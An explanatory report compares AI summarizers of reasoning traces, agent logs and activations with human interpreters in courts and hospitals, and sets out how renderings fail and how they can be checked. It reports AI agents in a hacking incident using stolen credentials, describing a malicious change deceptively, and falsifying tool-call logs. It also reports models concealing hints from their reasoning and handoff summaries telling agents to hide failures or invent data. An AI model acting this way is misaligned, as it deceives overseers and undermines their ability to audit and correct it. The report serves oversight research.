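# Checking AI systems that summarize or translate other AI systems for people

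## Why people read AI systems through other AI systems

People who want to know what an AI system did, or why, increasingly read an account that another AI system wrote. A language model such as Claude or GPT may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a question. Companies also run such models as agents, which use software tools for hours or days and exchange messages, and the logs soon become longer than anyone has time to read. So a second model reads the logs and writes a summary for the engineer, auditor or customer. Researchers have also begun to use models to translate the numbers inside a neural network into English.

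Courts have long faced a similar problem. A judge who speaks no Spanish must rely on an interpreter's English to understand a Spanish-speaking witness. Defense lawyers normally don't speak the defendant's language either and can't detect most interpreting errors themselves, according to Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*. *Challenging Interpreter Competence*, in the Pro Bono Desk Manual, says that an interpreter's mumbling and personal opinions about the case are easy to spot, but that an attorney who isn't fully bilingual may miss inaccuracies. Even listeners who know the language may have to set that knowledge aside. DiMotto (2009), a judge writing about a trial in which most witnesses spoke Hmong, explained that bilingual jurors must agree to accept the official interpretation whether or not they think it is right.

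An engineer with a million words of agent logs depends on an intermediary because the logs are too long. They may be in English, but they take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In the summer of 2026, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from the research organization Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a much larger body of material. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for each other. They had other agents read this material and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could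 and acknowledge that they deferred to the agents on much of the rest.

Three terms apply to both situations. The *source* is whatever somebody wants to understand, such as speech, a log, or a model's internal state. The *intermediary* is the person or AI system that summarizes or translates the source, and the *rendering* is the text or speech that reaches the reader.

### Three kinds of AI intermediary

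The most familiar of these systems summarize a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and this text is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why models need the trace for some calculations. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token. When a calculation has more steps than the stack allows, the model has to write part of it out as text and read it back in to continue, using the trace as memory. People can usually follow the trace because models learned language from human writing and mostly keep to ordinary meanings, but it may not include all of the relevant reasoning.

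Customers often can't see a model's reasoning trace. Some companies instead show them a *reasoning summary*, a shorter account that usually comes from a separate model. Anyone who reads English could read the original trace, given time, so the obstacle for customers is lack of access, which the company's own staff don't face.

A second kind of intermediary summarizes agents' transcripts and messages, as in the Hugging Face investigation. People can read these directly too, but METR's investigators found message-board entries and snippets of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, which slowed even their spot checks. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A single analysis agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts,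 so the report it gave human readers on the whole incident was based partly on reports from other agents.

The third kind of intermediary works from a source that nobody can read. As a model processes text, it encodes its internal state at each layer and text position in a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Activations carry rich information about what the model is computing, but they are opaque to human readers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses one model to turn an activation into text and another to turn that text back into an activation.

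A readable explanation can still be wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, Anthropic concedes that it can't directly check an explanation, because it doesn't know what the activation encodes. In one example, an NLA's explanation wrongly included "Wearing my white jacket" as a phrase from the text the model was reading. Anyone can catch that mistake by looking at the text, but if the explanation had included a made-up motive, there would have been no text to check it against.

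This third kind is becoming more important. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, overseers have to learn more about it from activations. Greenblatt considered it lucky that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had at least reasoned in natural language.

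### What can go wrong in a rendering

The U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* calls for a complete and accurate rendering that keeps the speaker's level of language, "without altering, omitting, or adding anything". *Florida Court Interpreter Rule 14.310* is worded almost identically but also forbids summarizing. Most AI intermediaries summarize, and a useful summary has to leave things out, so the courtroom standard needs loosening before it can apply to them. From here on, a *faithful rendering* means one that conveys what matters in the source without material omission, addition or change. This definition depends on a judgment about what is material. When a model writes the summary, it makes that judgment first, usually where the reader can't see it.

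Studies of human interpreters sort errors in slightly different ways. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study of Azeri and Persian speakers in an emergency department, used three groups, which are *omission* (words left out), *addition* (words put in) and *substitution* (wrong words). A fourth type, a change of *certainty or tone*, needs its own name because it can leave every fact intact. The table illustrates all four types with two invented sentences.

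| | A witness, through an interpreter | A reasoning trace, through a summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (in Spanish) "I think the car was blue, but it was getting dark." | "I think the date format breaks the test, but I haven't run it." |
| Omission | "I think the car was blue." | "The model thinks the date format breaks the test." |
| Addition | "I think the car was blue, with a dented door, but it was getting dark." | "The model thinks the date format breaks the test, as it did last week, but hasn't run it." |
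| Substitution | "I think the car was black, but it was getting dark." | "The model thinks the time zone breaks the test, but hasn't run it." |
| Certainty or tone | "The car was blue. It was getting dark." | "The date format breaks the test. A run is still to come." |

The dented door is also a *confabulation*, meaning a fluent, specific statement that the source does not support. One of METR's analysis agents produced several when it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

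The error in the last row is the hardest to catch from the rendering alone, because nothing in the rendering looks out of place. Kay, Ramirez and Hill's list of common mistakes by court interpreters, which Norton Tooby reproduces, includes several errors of this kind, such as dropping a witness's hesitations and unfinished sentences, adding or deleting markers of politeness, and cleaning up street language. Small changes of form can also alter what an answer means. In a dementia assessment that *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?* describes, a Swedish clinician asked a patient, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter turned this into a statement, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient replied "No", and the clinician took that as the answer to the original question, which the patient had never heard.

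There is reason to expect the same from models that summarize reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a company's summary may strip out the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure this risk, but other work has measured how summaries differ from traces.

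### Two links between a model and its reader

So far, this report has treated the trace as the original, like a witness's Spanish testimony in court. But a trace is itself a kind of report on the model's computation, so a summary can be wrong about that computation for two independent reasons. The trace may not reflect what actually produced the answer; when it does, the model shows *faithful reasoning*. The summary may also fail to render the trace faithfully.

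*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning trace. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt's influence bypasses the trace, though the trace may still look plausible and even agree with the answer.

Anthropic demonstrated such a shortcut in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint in the prompt. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered D. When the prompt included made-up metadata containing a hint, it switched to C without mentioning the metadata in its trace. Across the cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

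Even a perfect summary of that trace would omit the hint, because the trace omits it. The reader would get an accurate account of the trace but still come away with a false idea of why the model chose C.

It is less clear how often the first link breaks on real work. Anthropic pointed out that the quizzes were easy enough that the models didn't need their traces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other studies suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to complete the task, but it also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, where a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Mentioning a hint doesn't guarantee that a trace is faithful, either. Li and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model with false claims of expert endorsement. In their selected cases, 73% of the traces mentioned the supposed expert, but seven attempts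 to find where in the network the claim took effect didn't establish that the mention matched the mechanism.

The opposite failure occurred in the Hugging Face investigation, where the record was informative but the AI-written account of it was poor. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, with an innocuous and inaccurate description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't explicitly say that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged its account substantially misleading. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the behavior, it suggested that the first account might have *overstated* the concern. Better reasoning by the original agent would not have fixed these failures in the analysis.

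An agent's transcript also has to record its actions accurately. In over 7% of METR's transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified tool calls so that the log showed a different command from the one they ran. The falsifications investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. An honest summary of the log would have repeated a subtler falsification.

With activations, the first link nearly disappears, because an activation is part of the computation rather than an account of it. It is only a part, though, and Korbak and colleagues note that the activations at one layer don't represent the whole process behind an answer. The remaining question is almost entirely whether the rendering is accurate, and activations are the one source that readers can't consult to check it.

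Errors can also pass from one rendering into the next. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had medical students act out five Spanish–English consultations with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. They played the recordings to two commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other 12. In one scene the patient said, "I do not hear that well", and the interpreter left it out. One scribe's note recorded "no other hearing problems", the opposite of what the patient had said. The study was small and scripted, but the recordings contained the patient's Spanish as well as the interpreter's English, and in two cases one scribe recovered a symptom that the interpreter had dropped. An intermediary with access to the source may therefore be able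 to repair an earlier mistake.

Even when both links are sound, the AI reader may still judge the content poorly. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, and the correct answer, and asked them to grade the analysis. For one of the models under review, the panel's grades were exactly right 42% of the time. Always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Newer models will probably do better, as Li and colleagues expect.

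### Four checks from human interpreting

Courts, hospitals and diplomats can't follow their interpreters either, and they have developed four main ways of checking them. In *back-translation*, a second translator who hasn't seen the original puts the translation back into the first language, and someone compares the result with the original. A *check interpreter*, often hired by one party, listens to the first interpreter and objects to errors. *Certification* tests interpreters before they start work. *Recordings* let others review the original speech later, correct the transcript and catalogue the errors.

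Each check has requirements that human languages usually meet, so people in a courtroom rarely need to think about them. Applying a check to AI systems therefore requires knowing what it needs, whether those needs are met, and which of the four types of error it catches. For example, a laboratory can store an activation exactly, which gives it a better recording than any court has. But a recording helps only if somebody can understand it. A court can nearly always find another Spanish speaker, while a laboratory may have nobody who can read the activation directly.

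## How AI-written summaries differ from what they summarize

The "thinking" that Claude or ChatGPT shows above an answer is usually a summary of a hidden reasoning trace, written by a second model that is often smaller and cheaper. *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that the model doing the reasoning never receives the summary. That model therefore cannot correct mistakes in it.

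In a sample from the guide, a customer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary names Euclid's algorithm, lists three divisions and gives 21. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but a reader can't tell from the summary whether the trace goes straight to this solution or includes other attempts first.

In a sample from OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a model is asked for the capital of France and replies in six words that it is Paris. The summary of its reasoning runs to more than 70 words and includes the thought that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". The customer cannot tell whether the model did consider adding some charm or whether the trace was very short and the summarizer padded it out.

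### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show

The three companies' policies are now very similar. The table draws on the guides from Anthropic and OpenAI and on Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three documents describe the API, the interface through which a customer's software calls a model.

| Company | Raw trace | Reasoning summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No setting returns it | Off by default on newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2; customers can switch it on |
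| OpenAI | The API doesn't return it | Off unless the customer asks for it; the level of detail depends on the model |
| Google | The API returns only a summary | Off by default; may be empty for simple requests or for reasoning in images |

The companies' stated reasons differ more. Anthropic says summarizing keeps the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", and that leaving the summary off lets the answer start appearing sooner. OpenAI cites "safeguards against distillation" in explaining why it removes earlier reasoning from a conversation if the customer switches to another family of models. Distillation means training one model on another's output, which a competitor could do with reasoning traces. OpenAI may also require organizations to verify themselves before getting summaries from its latest models. Google mainly describes what summaries are good for, and advises developers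 to study them "to understand failures and improve prompts". Summaries must be accurate for that advice to work, but they can prevent copying or misuse even if they are inaccurate.

Customers of all three companies pay for the full trace. The companies report or bill for the number of tokens, so a customer can estimate how much text a summary replaced, but not what the text contained. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer isn't a reliable way to recover that text, because several Claude models may refuse.

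Anthropic used to show customers much more of its models' reasoning. In mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's guide, *Extended thinking*. The Claude 4 models, released that May, came with a summarizer, but Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic as saying that only around 5% of thought processes were long enough to trigger it, so customers saw the rest in full. By mid-2026, when McCanna, a user of Anthropic's coding tool, looked for the model's reasoning in his session logs, he found only an encrypted string of 600 characters. He adds in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that getting the full text requires an enterprise agreement.

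### Comparing summaries with traces

Measuring what a summary changes requires comparing it with the trace, and these policies let few outsiders do that. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared displayed summaries with hidden traces and found the traces more detailed. Any summary is expected to omit detail, but this finding doesn't establish what kind is lost. The loss may not matter much in a mathematics problem, because a reader can check the argument on its own merits. Someone who wants to know why an agent deleted a file has no similar check, because much of what they need to know is when the model formed its plan and how sure it was.

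The companies hold both texts and could measure what the summaries lose, but the tests OpenAI has described checked whether the summaries contained material they shouldn't. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report on one of its first reasoning models, describes a test that gave the company's standard set of harmful requests to o1-preview, a sibling model with the same summarizer. In 0.06% of completions, the summary contained disallowed content and the answer didn't. A further test found no summaries that improperly reproduced training data. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that the company's summarizer scored 0.95 on a measure of avoiding content that breaks its policies.

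A summary could pass all of these tests and still misdescribe the trace completely. The o1 test may penalize accuracy, because it compares the summary with the answer rather than with the trace, and OpenAI interprets a mismatch as harmful content that the summarizer introduced. If the model worked through a dangerous recipe in its trace before deciding to refuse, a summary would fail the test if it reported this in detail but pass if it left it out. OpenAI also trained the summarizer not to produce disallowed content. That is sensible for a consumer product, but it could lead the summarizer to omit some of the passages that a safety reviewer would want to read.

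Anthropic's guide says summarization "preserves the key ideas" of the reasoning but gives no figures to support this. Such figures would have to come from the kind of testing that courts require of interpreters before they start work.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives some idea of how much a reader might lose by seeing a summary instead of the full reasoning trace. OpenAI built 24 test environments in which a monitor, itself an AI model, had to determine, for example, whether another model had cheated or relied on a hint. Monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Someone who reads a summary presumably falls between the two, but OpenAI reported no results for monitors that read the displayed summaries, so it isn't clear where.

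In a side experiment, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor either the new answer alone or the answer with the model's new reasoning. The answer alone helped the monitor less. OpenAI concluded that models aren't forthcoming in what they tell the user but reveal more in their reasoning. This suggests caution about summaries, which are also written for users, although by a different model.

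Sometimes there is no summary at all. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) had GPT-5.5 suggest academic references, then looked in its reasoning summaries for signs of care, such as checking that a publication exists. Summaries were missing for 138 runs at low reasoning effort and 101 at high effort, although the model had produced references in all of them. The paper scored each of these runs 1, meaning no observable care, but warns that this doesn't establish that the model took none. Because more of the missing summaries came from low-effort runs, the scoring alone could make low-effort reasoning look more careless than it was.

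### How likely a telling fact is to survive

A simple calculation shows how easily a short summary can lose something important. Suppose a trace has 40 sentences, and three of them mention that the model found an answer key and copied from it. A summarizer keeps a fifth of the sentences, without regard to importance. Each mention then has a 0.8 chance of disappearing. The chance that all three disappear is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so the chance that at least one survives is

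1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

The reader would learn about the answer key roughly half the time. (This assumes the summarizer keeps or drops each sentence independently. If it keeps exactly 8 of the 40, the figure is 50%.) A fact that the model mentions once has a 20% chance of reaching the reader, and a fact would need 14 mentions for that chance to exceed 95%.

The same random cutting can make a model's claims look more certain than they were. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "The customer was charged twice," followed by "I'm guessing from the timestamps." If the summary includes the first sentence, there is an 80% chance that it omits the second. Random cutting is just as likely to keep only the second sentence, but a summarizer that writes readable prose would probably drop it because, unlike the first, it makes no sense alone.

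Real summarizers should in some ways do better than one that picks sentences at random. A capable model can recognize that copying from an answer key is important. It can also merge three passing mentions into one sentence, and may take the repetition as a sign that the fact matters. If each mention had a 60% chance of being kept instead of 20%, at least one would be kept 94% of the time.

The actual chance of survival may also be lower, because the calculation assumes that the three mentions survive or disappear independently. A summarizer that treats the first mention as a digression will probably treat the other two the same way. If all three are always kept or dropped together, the chance falls back to 20%. A summarizer working to convey the "key ideas" of a solution may also reasonably focus on the mathematical steps, since what matters to an auditor is often a minor detail of the task.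 The wording of the trace matters too, because a summarizer may fail to identify "the file from earlier" as the answer key.

Which of these effects dominates will depend on the summarizer and its instructions. A company could find out by planting known facts in traces and counting how many appear in the summaries.

### Summaries of what agents did

People who review the work of agents may see it only after more than one round of summarizing, as in the Hugging Face investigation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic monitors "computer use", a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer. A model summarizes small pieces of activity and then summarizes the summaries, which gives a human reviewer an overview to start from. The overview can reveal a pattern of misuse spread over hundreds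 of harmless-looking steps, which someone reading the steps one at a time might well miss. Sumers and colleagues describe the work as early research with room to improve.

Summarizing the summaries cuts the text a second time. If each round kept a random fifth of the text, a single mention would have a 4% chance of reaching the overview, and the chance that at least one of three mentions reached it would be about 12%, compared with 49% after one round. A summarizer instructed to look for misuse should do much better, but a fact dropped in the first round can't come back in the second. The reviewer can return to the original logs, but is unlikely to do so unless something in the overview looks wrong.

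*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a related method for auditing agents. A model writes a ledger of what an agent did, and other models later check the ledger against various policies, which takes less compute than rereading the whole log for each policy. The paper warns that a ledger with no violations doesn't prove the agent complied. Any fact the ledger leaves out is missing from every later check, so organizations should keep the original logs.

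Agents also report on their own work as they go. Between steps, some recent Claude models write short updates telling the person watching what they have just found and what they will do next. According to Anthropic, even these updates pass through a summarizer. The customer's software receives a sentence or two, but when it sends the update back as part of the conversation, the model receives the full original. The agent and the person supervising it therefore work from different versions of the same message.

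### Counting the errors

Agents also write summaries for themselves. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches that limit, the agent writes a handoff summary. The system then drops most of the earlier history, and the agent continues from the summary. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this automatically, often without anyone reading the summary.

Handoff summaries are easier to check than most summaries because researchers can build tasks with known right answers. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave agents simulated office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of which actions the agent could take and which needed approval. Two AI readers looked for statements in the summaries that contradicted the ledger. Of roughly 1,000 summaries by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1.2% contained a nonexistent restriction and 0.1% a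 nonexistent permission. For gpt-oss-20b, a somewhat larger open model from OpenAI, the figures were 2.4% and 1.3%.

The true rates are probably higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple program had already flagged, and they were stricter than people about what counted as an error. Chu checked 60 of their decisions by hand, agreed with six of the seven errors they had confirmed, and found 12 more that they had not confirmed.

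The false permissions show overstated certainty. Chu traced 42 of them. In 18, somebody had given approval and then withdrawn it, but the summary presented it as still valid. Another 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron is a program that runs jobs on a schedule). In these cases, the agents had read something relevant but lost the detail that made it unreliable.

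Such errors affected what the agents did next. Chu restored each task to the moment of the handoff and ran it again with neutral filler in place of the false permission. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48, though Chu decided only after seeing the data to pool the first set. False restrictions seemed to matter less. Agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the false restriction and in 119 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

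An error rate of one or two percent can add up over a long task with many handoffs. If each handoff had an independent 1% chance of introducing a false rule, an agent that went through 50 handoffs would have about a 40% chance of picking up at least one false rule. A false rule may also last, because the agent writing the next summary reads it as part of its own notes.

Larger models may well make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still make some. Chu cites figures from OpenAI, which found that some handoff summaries contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without saying so. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries that one of its models wrote during training and 0.27% of those by another. It says better grading during training lowered the rate in later runs.

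All these figures count things that summaries added or distorted. Omissions are harder to count, because the researcher first has to decide what the summary should have included, but their effects can be just as serious. Chu cites a study in which agents took prohibited actions after a summary dropped the safety rule against them.

A summarizer chosen for the quality of its writing could be one of the less accurate ones. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared models and prompting methods on ordinary documents, not reasoning traces, and used software rather than readers to score the summaries. GPT-5 scored best on whether the source supported the summary. Across the methods, though, summaries closer to a reference summary, a common measure of quality, tended to be less faithful to the source (correlation −0.685). Most of the methods that had a model reason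 explicitly before summarizing had high quality scores.

A small change to the agents' instructions can prevent some errors. Many of the invented restrictions in Chu's first set of tasks came from a vague line in those instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. The agents still asked for approval about as often when they needed it.

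## Back-translation and what it misses

Chu could count errors in agents' handoff summaries because each task came with a ledger of right answers. Translation clients usually have no such ledger and often can't read the translation. In back-translation, a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the text back into the client's language. The client can then compare this version with the original and raise any differences with both translators.

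The psychologist Richard Brislin did the most to spread back-translation, though he didn't invent it. In his study *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam, who spoke ten languages between them, translated or back-translated six short essays. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) describes the work in detail. Brislin recommended several rounds of translation and back-translation, until the original and back-translated English showed no differences in meaning. During these rounds, the researcher could also reword the original English where it wouldn't translate. Researchers still had to test the final translation on real respondents. Translating one personality questionnaire into Chamorro, a language of Guam, took three rounds and more than 200 hours.

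Back-translation is now routine for questionnaires that patients fill in about their health, and is also used for consent forms and legal documents. Bennett's *Reviewing Translated Scales* calls it the gold standard for these questionnaires, and *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires* (Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) reports a general consensus in that field that it is an important step. It is rarely the only step. *Validity evidence of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* describes a Brazilian version of an American hospital survey. Two people translated the questions into Portuguese, two native English speakers translated the agreed version back, and a committee of 11 reviewed the result before a pre-test.

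Survey researchers are less keen on back-translation. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, describe good practice in their field as team translation, in which two translators work separately and then settle their differences with reviewers who also know the language. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, quoted in cApStAn's *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, describe what a back-translation can tell you as "only limited". One reason is that nobody in the basic procedure assesses the translation that respondents will read.

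The method also needs a fixed text and time, so it suits documents much better than live interpreting. A doctor can improvise a version by repeating back what the patient seems to have said. *Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States* (Flores, 2006) describes a Boston consultation in which a 12-year-old patient, Raul, had to interpret for his mother. She said he had been *mareado*, dizzy. The doctor asked whether she meant that he looked yellow, Raul passed the question on, and she replied that he had been dizzy and pale. Raul then told the doctor, "Like I was like paralyzed". The doctor's question exposed the first mistake, but the mother's correction had to go through the same interpreter.

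### How a bad translation passes

Brislin gave three reasons why a back-translation might match the original even when the translation was poor. The two translators may share a habit of pairing words that aren't equivalent, such as *amigo* and "friend". The second translator may work out what a clumsy passage was meant to say and fix it in the back-translation. Or the first translator may keep the grammar of the original language, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless to ordinary readers.

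Treating the Spanish word *intoxicado* as equivalent to the English "intoxicated" contributed to a medical disaster in 1980. On January 22, Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old in South Florida, developed a severe headache and collapsed. His Cuban family thought a hamburger had made him ill and described him as *intoxicado*, which in Cuban Spanish means ill from something one ate, according to Price-Wise in *An Intoxicating Error*. The hospital treated him for a drug overdose, but he was bleeding in the brain. Doctors reconsidered too late to prevent quadriplegia, after more than 36 hours by Flores's account. The case ended in a $71 million settlement to pay for lifelong 24-hour care.

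It is less clear who mistranslated the word. Flores writes that the girlfriend and her mother repeated it to paramedics who spoke no Spanish, and that the paramedics took it to mean "intoxicated". Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), which draws on Price-Wise's research, quotes Ramirez's own mother telling the doctor in broken English that the hamburger had "intoxiCAted him", and that there had been no alcohol or drugs. Other factors also contributed to the misdiagnosis. Canopy's *Intoxicado what can happen with the misinterpretation of a single word* includes an account where the physical exam also pointed to an overdose at first, and Price-Wise adds that the girlfriend had mentioned an argument.

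Back-translation could easily have missed this dangerous error, and it might have flagged a correct translation instead. Suppose an interpreter had written down "He is intoxicated" and a second interpreter had translated it back into Spanish. The obvious choice is *Está intoxicado*, which matches what the family said. A correct version, "He is ill from something he ate", might have come back as *Está enfermo por algo que comió*, and a Spanish speaker comparing that with the family's words might well have questioned it.

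This outcome isn't certain, because a second translator who thought first of alcohol might have written *borracho* (drunk) and exposed the problem. But the original Spanish word is broad enough to make the mistake easy. A medical interpreter in NPR's *In The Hospital, A Bad Translation Can Destroy A Life* explains that it can refer to food, a drug or anything else that has made someone sick. The mistake happened even though one of the doctors present spoke Spanish. That doctor was from Bolivia, where, according to Working Immigrants, people don't know the Cuban meaning.

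### How a good translation fails

Behr and Hanke give three examples from a European survey, and back-translation worked in only one. In a question about charities, "campaigning" came back as "election campaigning", which exposed a real mistake, because the German translator had used *Wahlkampf*, the word for an election campaign. "I have felt downhearted and depressed" came back as "I've felt low and depressed", which looks fine, but the German version had *depressiv*, which is closer to the clinical condition than to an ordinary low mood. "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looks like a problem but was a false alarm.

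False alarms take time to investigate, and they can also encourage overly literal translation. A translator who knows the work will be back-translated has a reason to stay close to the original wording. cApStAn, a translation-quality firm, warns that literal versions tend to score well even when they make worse survey questions.

Back-translation catches some kinds of error much more easily than others. If the first translator drops a sentence, the second normally can't restore it, so it will be missing from the back-translation. Errors of tone are harder to catch. Many languages have a formal and an informal "you", and cApStAn points out that both will probably come back into English as the same word. A reviewer who reads only the English could therefore miss that a questionnaire addresses elderly patients like children.

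### Comparing back-translation with bilingual review

In Brislin's study, English-speaking readers counted errors of meaning by comparing the essays with their back-translations, while bilingual readers counted errors in the translations themselves. The two counts had a correlation of 0.58, so one explained only about a third of the variation in the other (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Two of the English-speaking readers agreed on only 51% to 64% of the errors, depending on the essay.

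Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), found much the same in the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. People who repeated the official comparison of originals with back-translations were inconsistent in the flaws they detected. Native speakers' direct checks of the translations then showed that back-translation had uncovered some problems but had also raised quite a number of false alarms and missed many other problems.

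Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015) tested back-translation experimentally in *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*. They produced four French versions of an English questionnaire, with or without back-translation and with or without an expert committee. Fifteen bilingual people compared the versions with the original and ranked those that had gone through the committee best. The researchers also randomly assigned the versions to more than 4,000 patients with arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes, and all four performed about equally well statistically.

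A later German experiment had a similar result. In *Back translation vs. team translation approach*, Behr (2022), working with Michael Braun, started from first-draft translations of survey questions that contained 29 known problems. Back-translation and correction left 22 of them in place, while team review removed them all. Yet when 972 people answered the survey online, only 5 of the 15 questions tested got significantly different answers in the two versions, and the researchers could clearly attribute only one of those differences to an error that back-translation had left in.

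Both experiments favor direct review, though they partly measure the benefit of involving more bilingual people. The similar survey results are less reassuring than they look, because a survey averages the answers of hundreds of people, most of whom can understand a question despite an odd word. Ramirez's doctors had only one patient and a few sentences to work from, so a single wrong word could matter more.

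Coulthard, a medical translator, wants to abandon back-translation, arguing that it detects poor command of a language and that expert translators don't need it. In one demonstration, two experts discussed and revised each other's work. A back-translation of a draft then found no new problems and missed many they had already discussed. But a second demonstration, with a simpler process, produced an unacceptable translation because one translator was, in Coulthard's words, "either not expert or not professional". A client who can't read the language can't easily tell which kind of translator they have hired, so back-translation may still be worth having as a crude check.

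### Asking the source and the summary the same questions

Round trips have a poor reputation in machine translation too. *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation* (2010) quotes a researcher who said they were good for "absolutely nothing." One problem is that when software leaves a difficult word untranslated, the word comes back intact. Round trips are still used, though. *The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation* (2025) tests language models with round trips from Chinese to English and back.

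Back-translation is even less reliable for checking summaries, because a summarizer leaves material out on purpose. Suppose a long reasoning trace becomes "The agent found the fault in the payment code and fixed it." A second model asked to rebuild the trace from this sentence would probably write a plausible story in which the agent reads an error message, tries a fix and runs the tests. That story won't match the real trace closely, but the same would be true if the summary were excellent, so the mismatch is weak evidence of a bad summary.

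A partial match doesn't prove much either. If the reconstruction correctly says that the agent ran the tests, the second model may have added that because programmers usually run tests, not because of anything in the summary. Brislin's translator repaired a clumsy passage in a similar way, but a language model can fill in far more. An omission in ordinary translation usually leaves a visible gap, but here the model may fill it.

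It makes more sense to answer the same questions from the source and from the summary, then compare the answers. This would have caught the mistranslation of *intoxicado*. In the family's story, the answer to "What made him ill?" is a hamburger, but "He is intoxicated" gives no clear answer.

For a summary, one reader answers questions from the full source and another answers the same questions from the summary alone. Either reader can be a person or a model, and both may answer "can't tell." If only the summary reader can't tell, the summary has left something out. If both give definite answers but they differ, the summary has changed a fact or overstated how certain it was. If only the source reader can't tell, the summary has probably added something.

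Suppose an agent has to delete backups more than 90 days old. Its trace records that it deleted 15 folders and freed 60 GB. One folder had no date, so the agent guessed its age from the name. Another contained a note reading "keep for legal", which the agent decided was out of date. The summary reads, "The agent deleted 15 backup folders, all more than 90 days old, and freed 60 GB."

| Question | Answer from the trace | Answer from the summary |
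|---|---|---|
| How many folders did the agent delete? | 15 | 15 |
| How much space did it free? | 60 GB | 60 GB |
| Did it know that every folder was old enough? | No, it guessed for one | Yes |
| Did it see any reason to keep a folder? | Yes, a note about legal needs | Can't tell |

Someone who asks only the first two questions will find nothing wrong with the summary. They need the third question to detect the false certainty and the fourth to find the omission that could end up in court.

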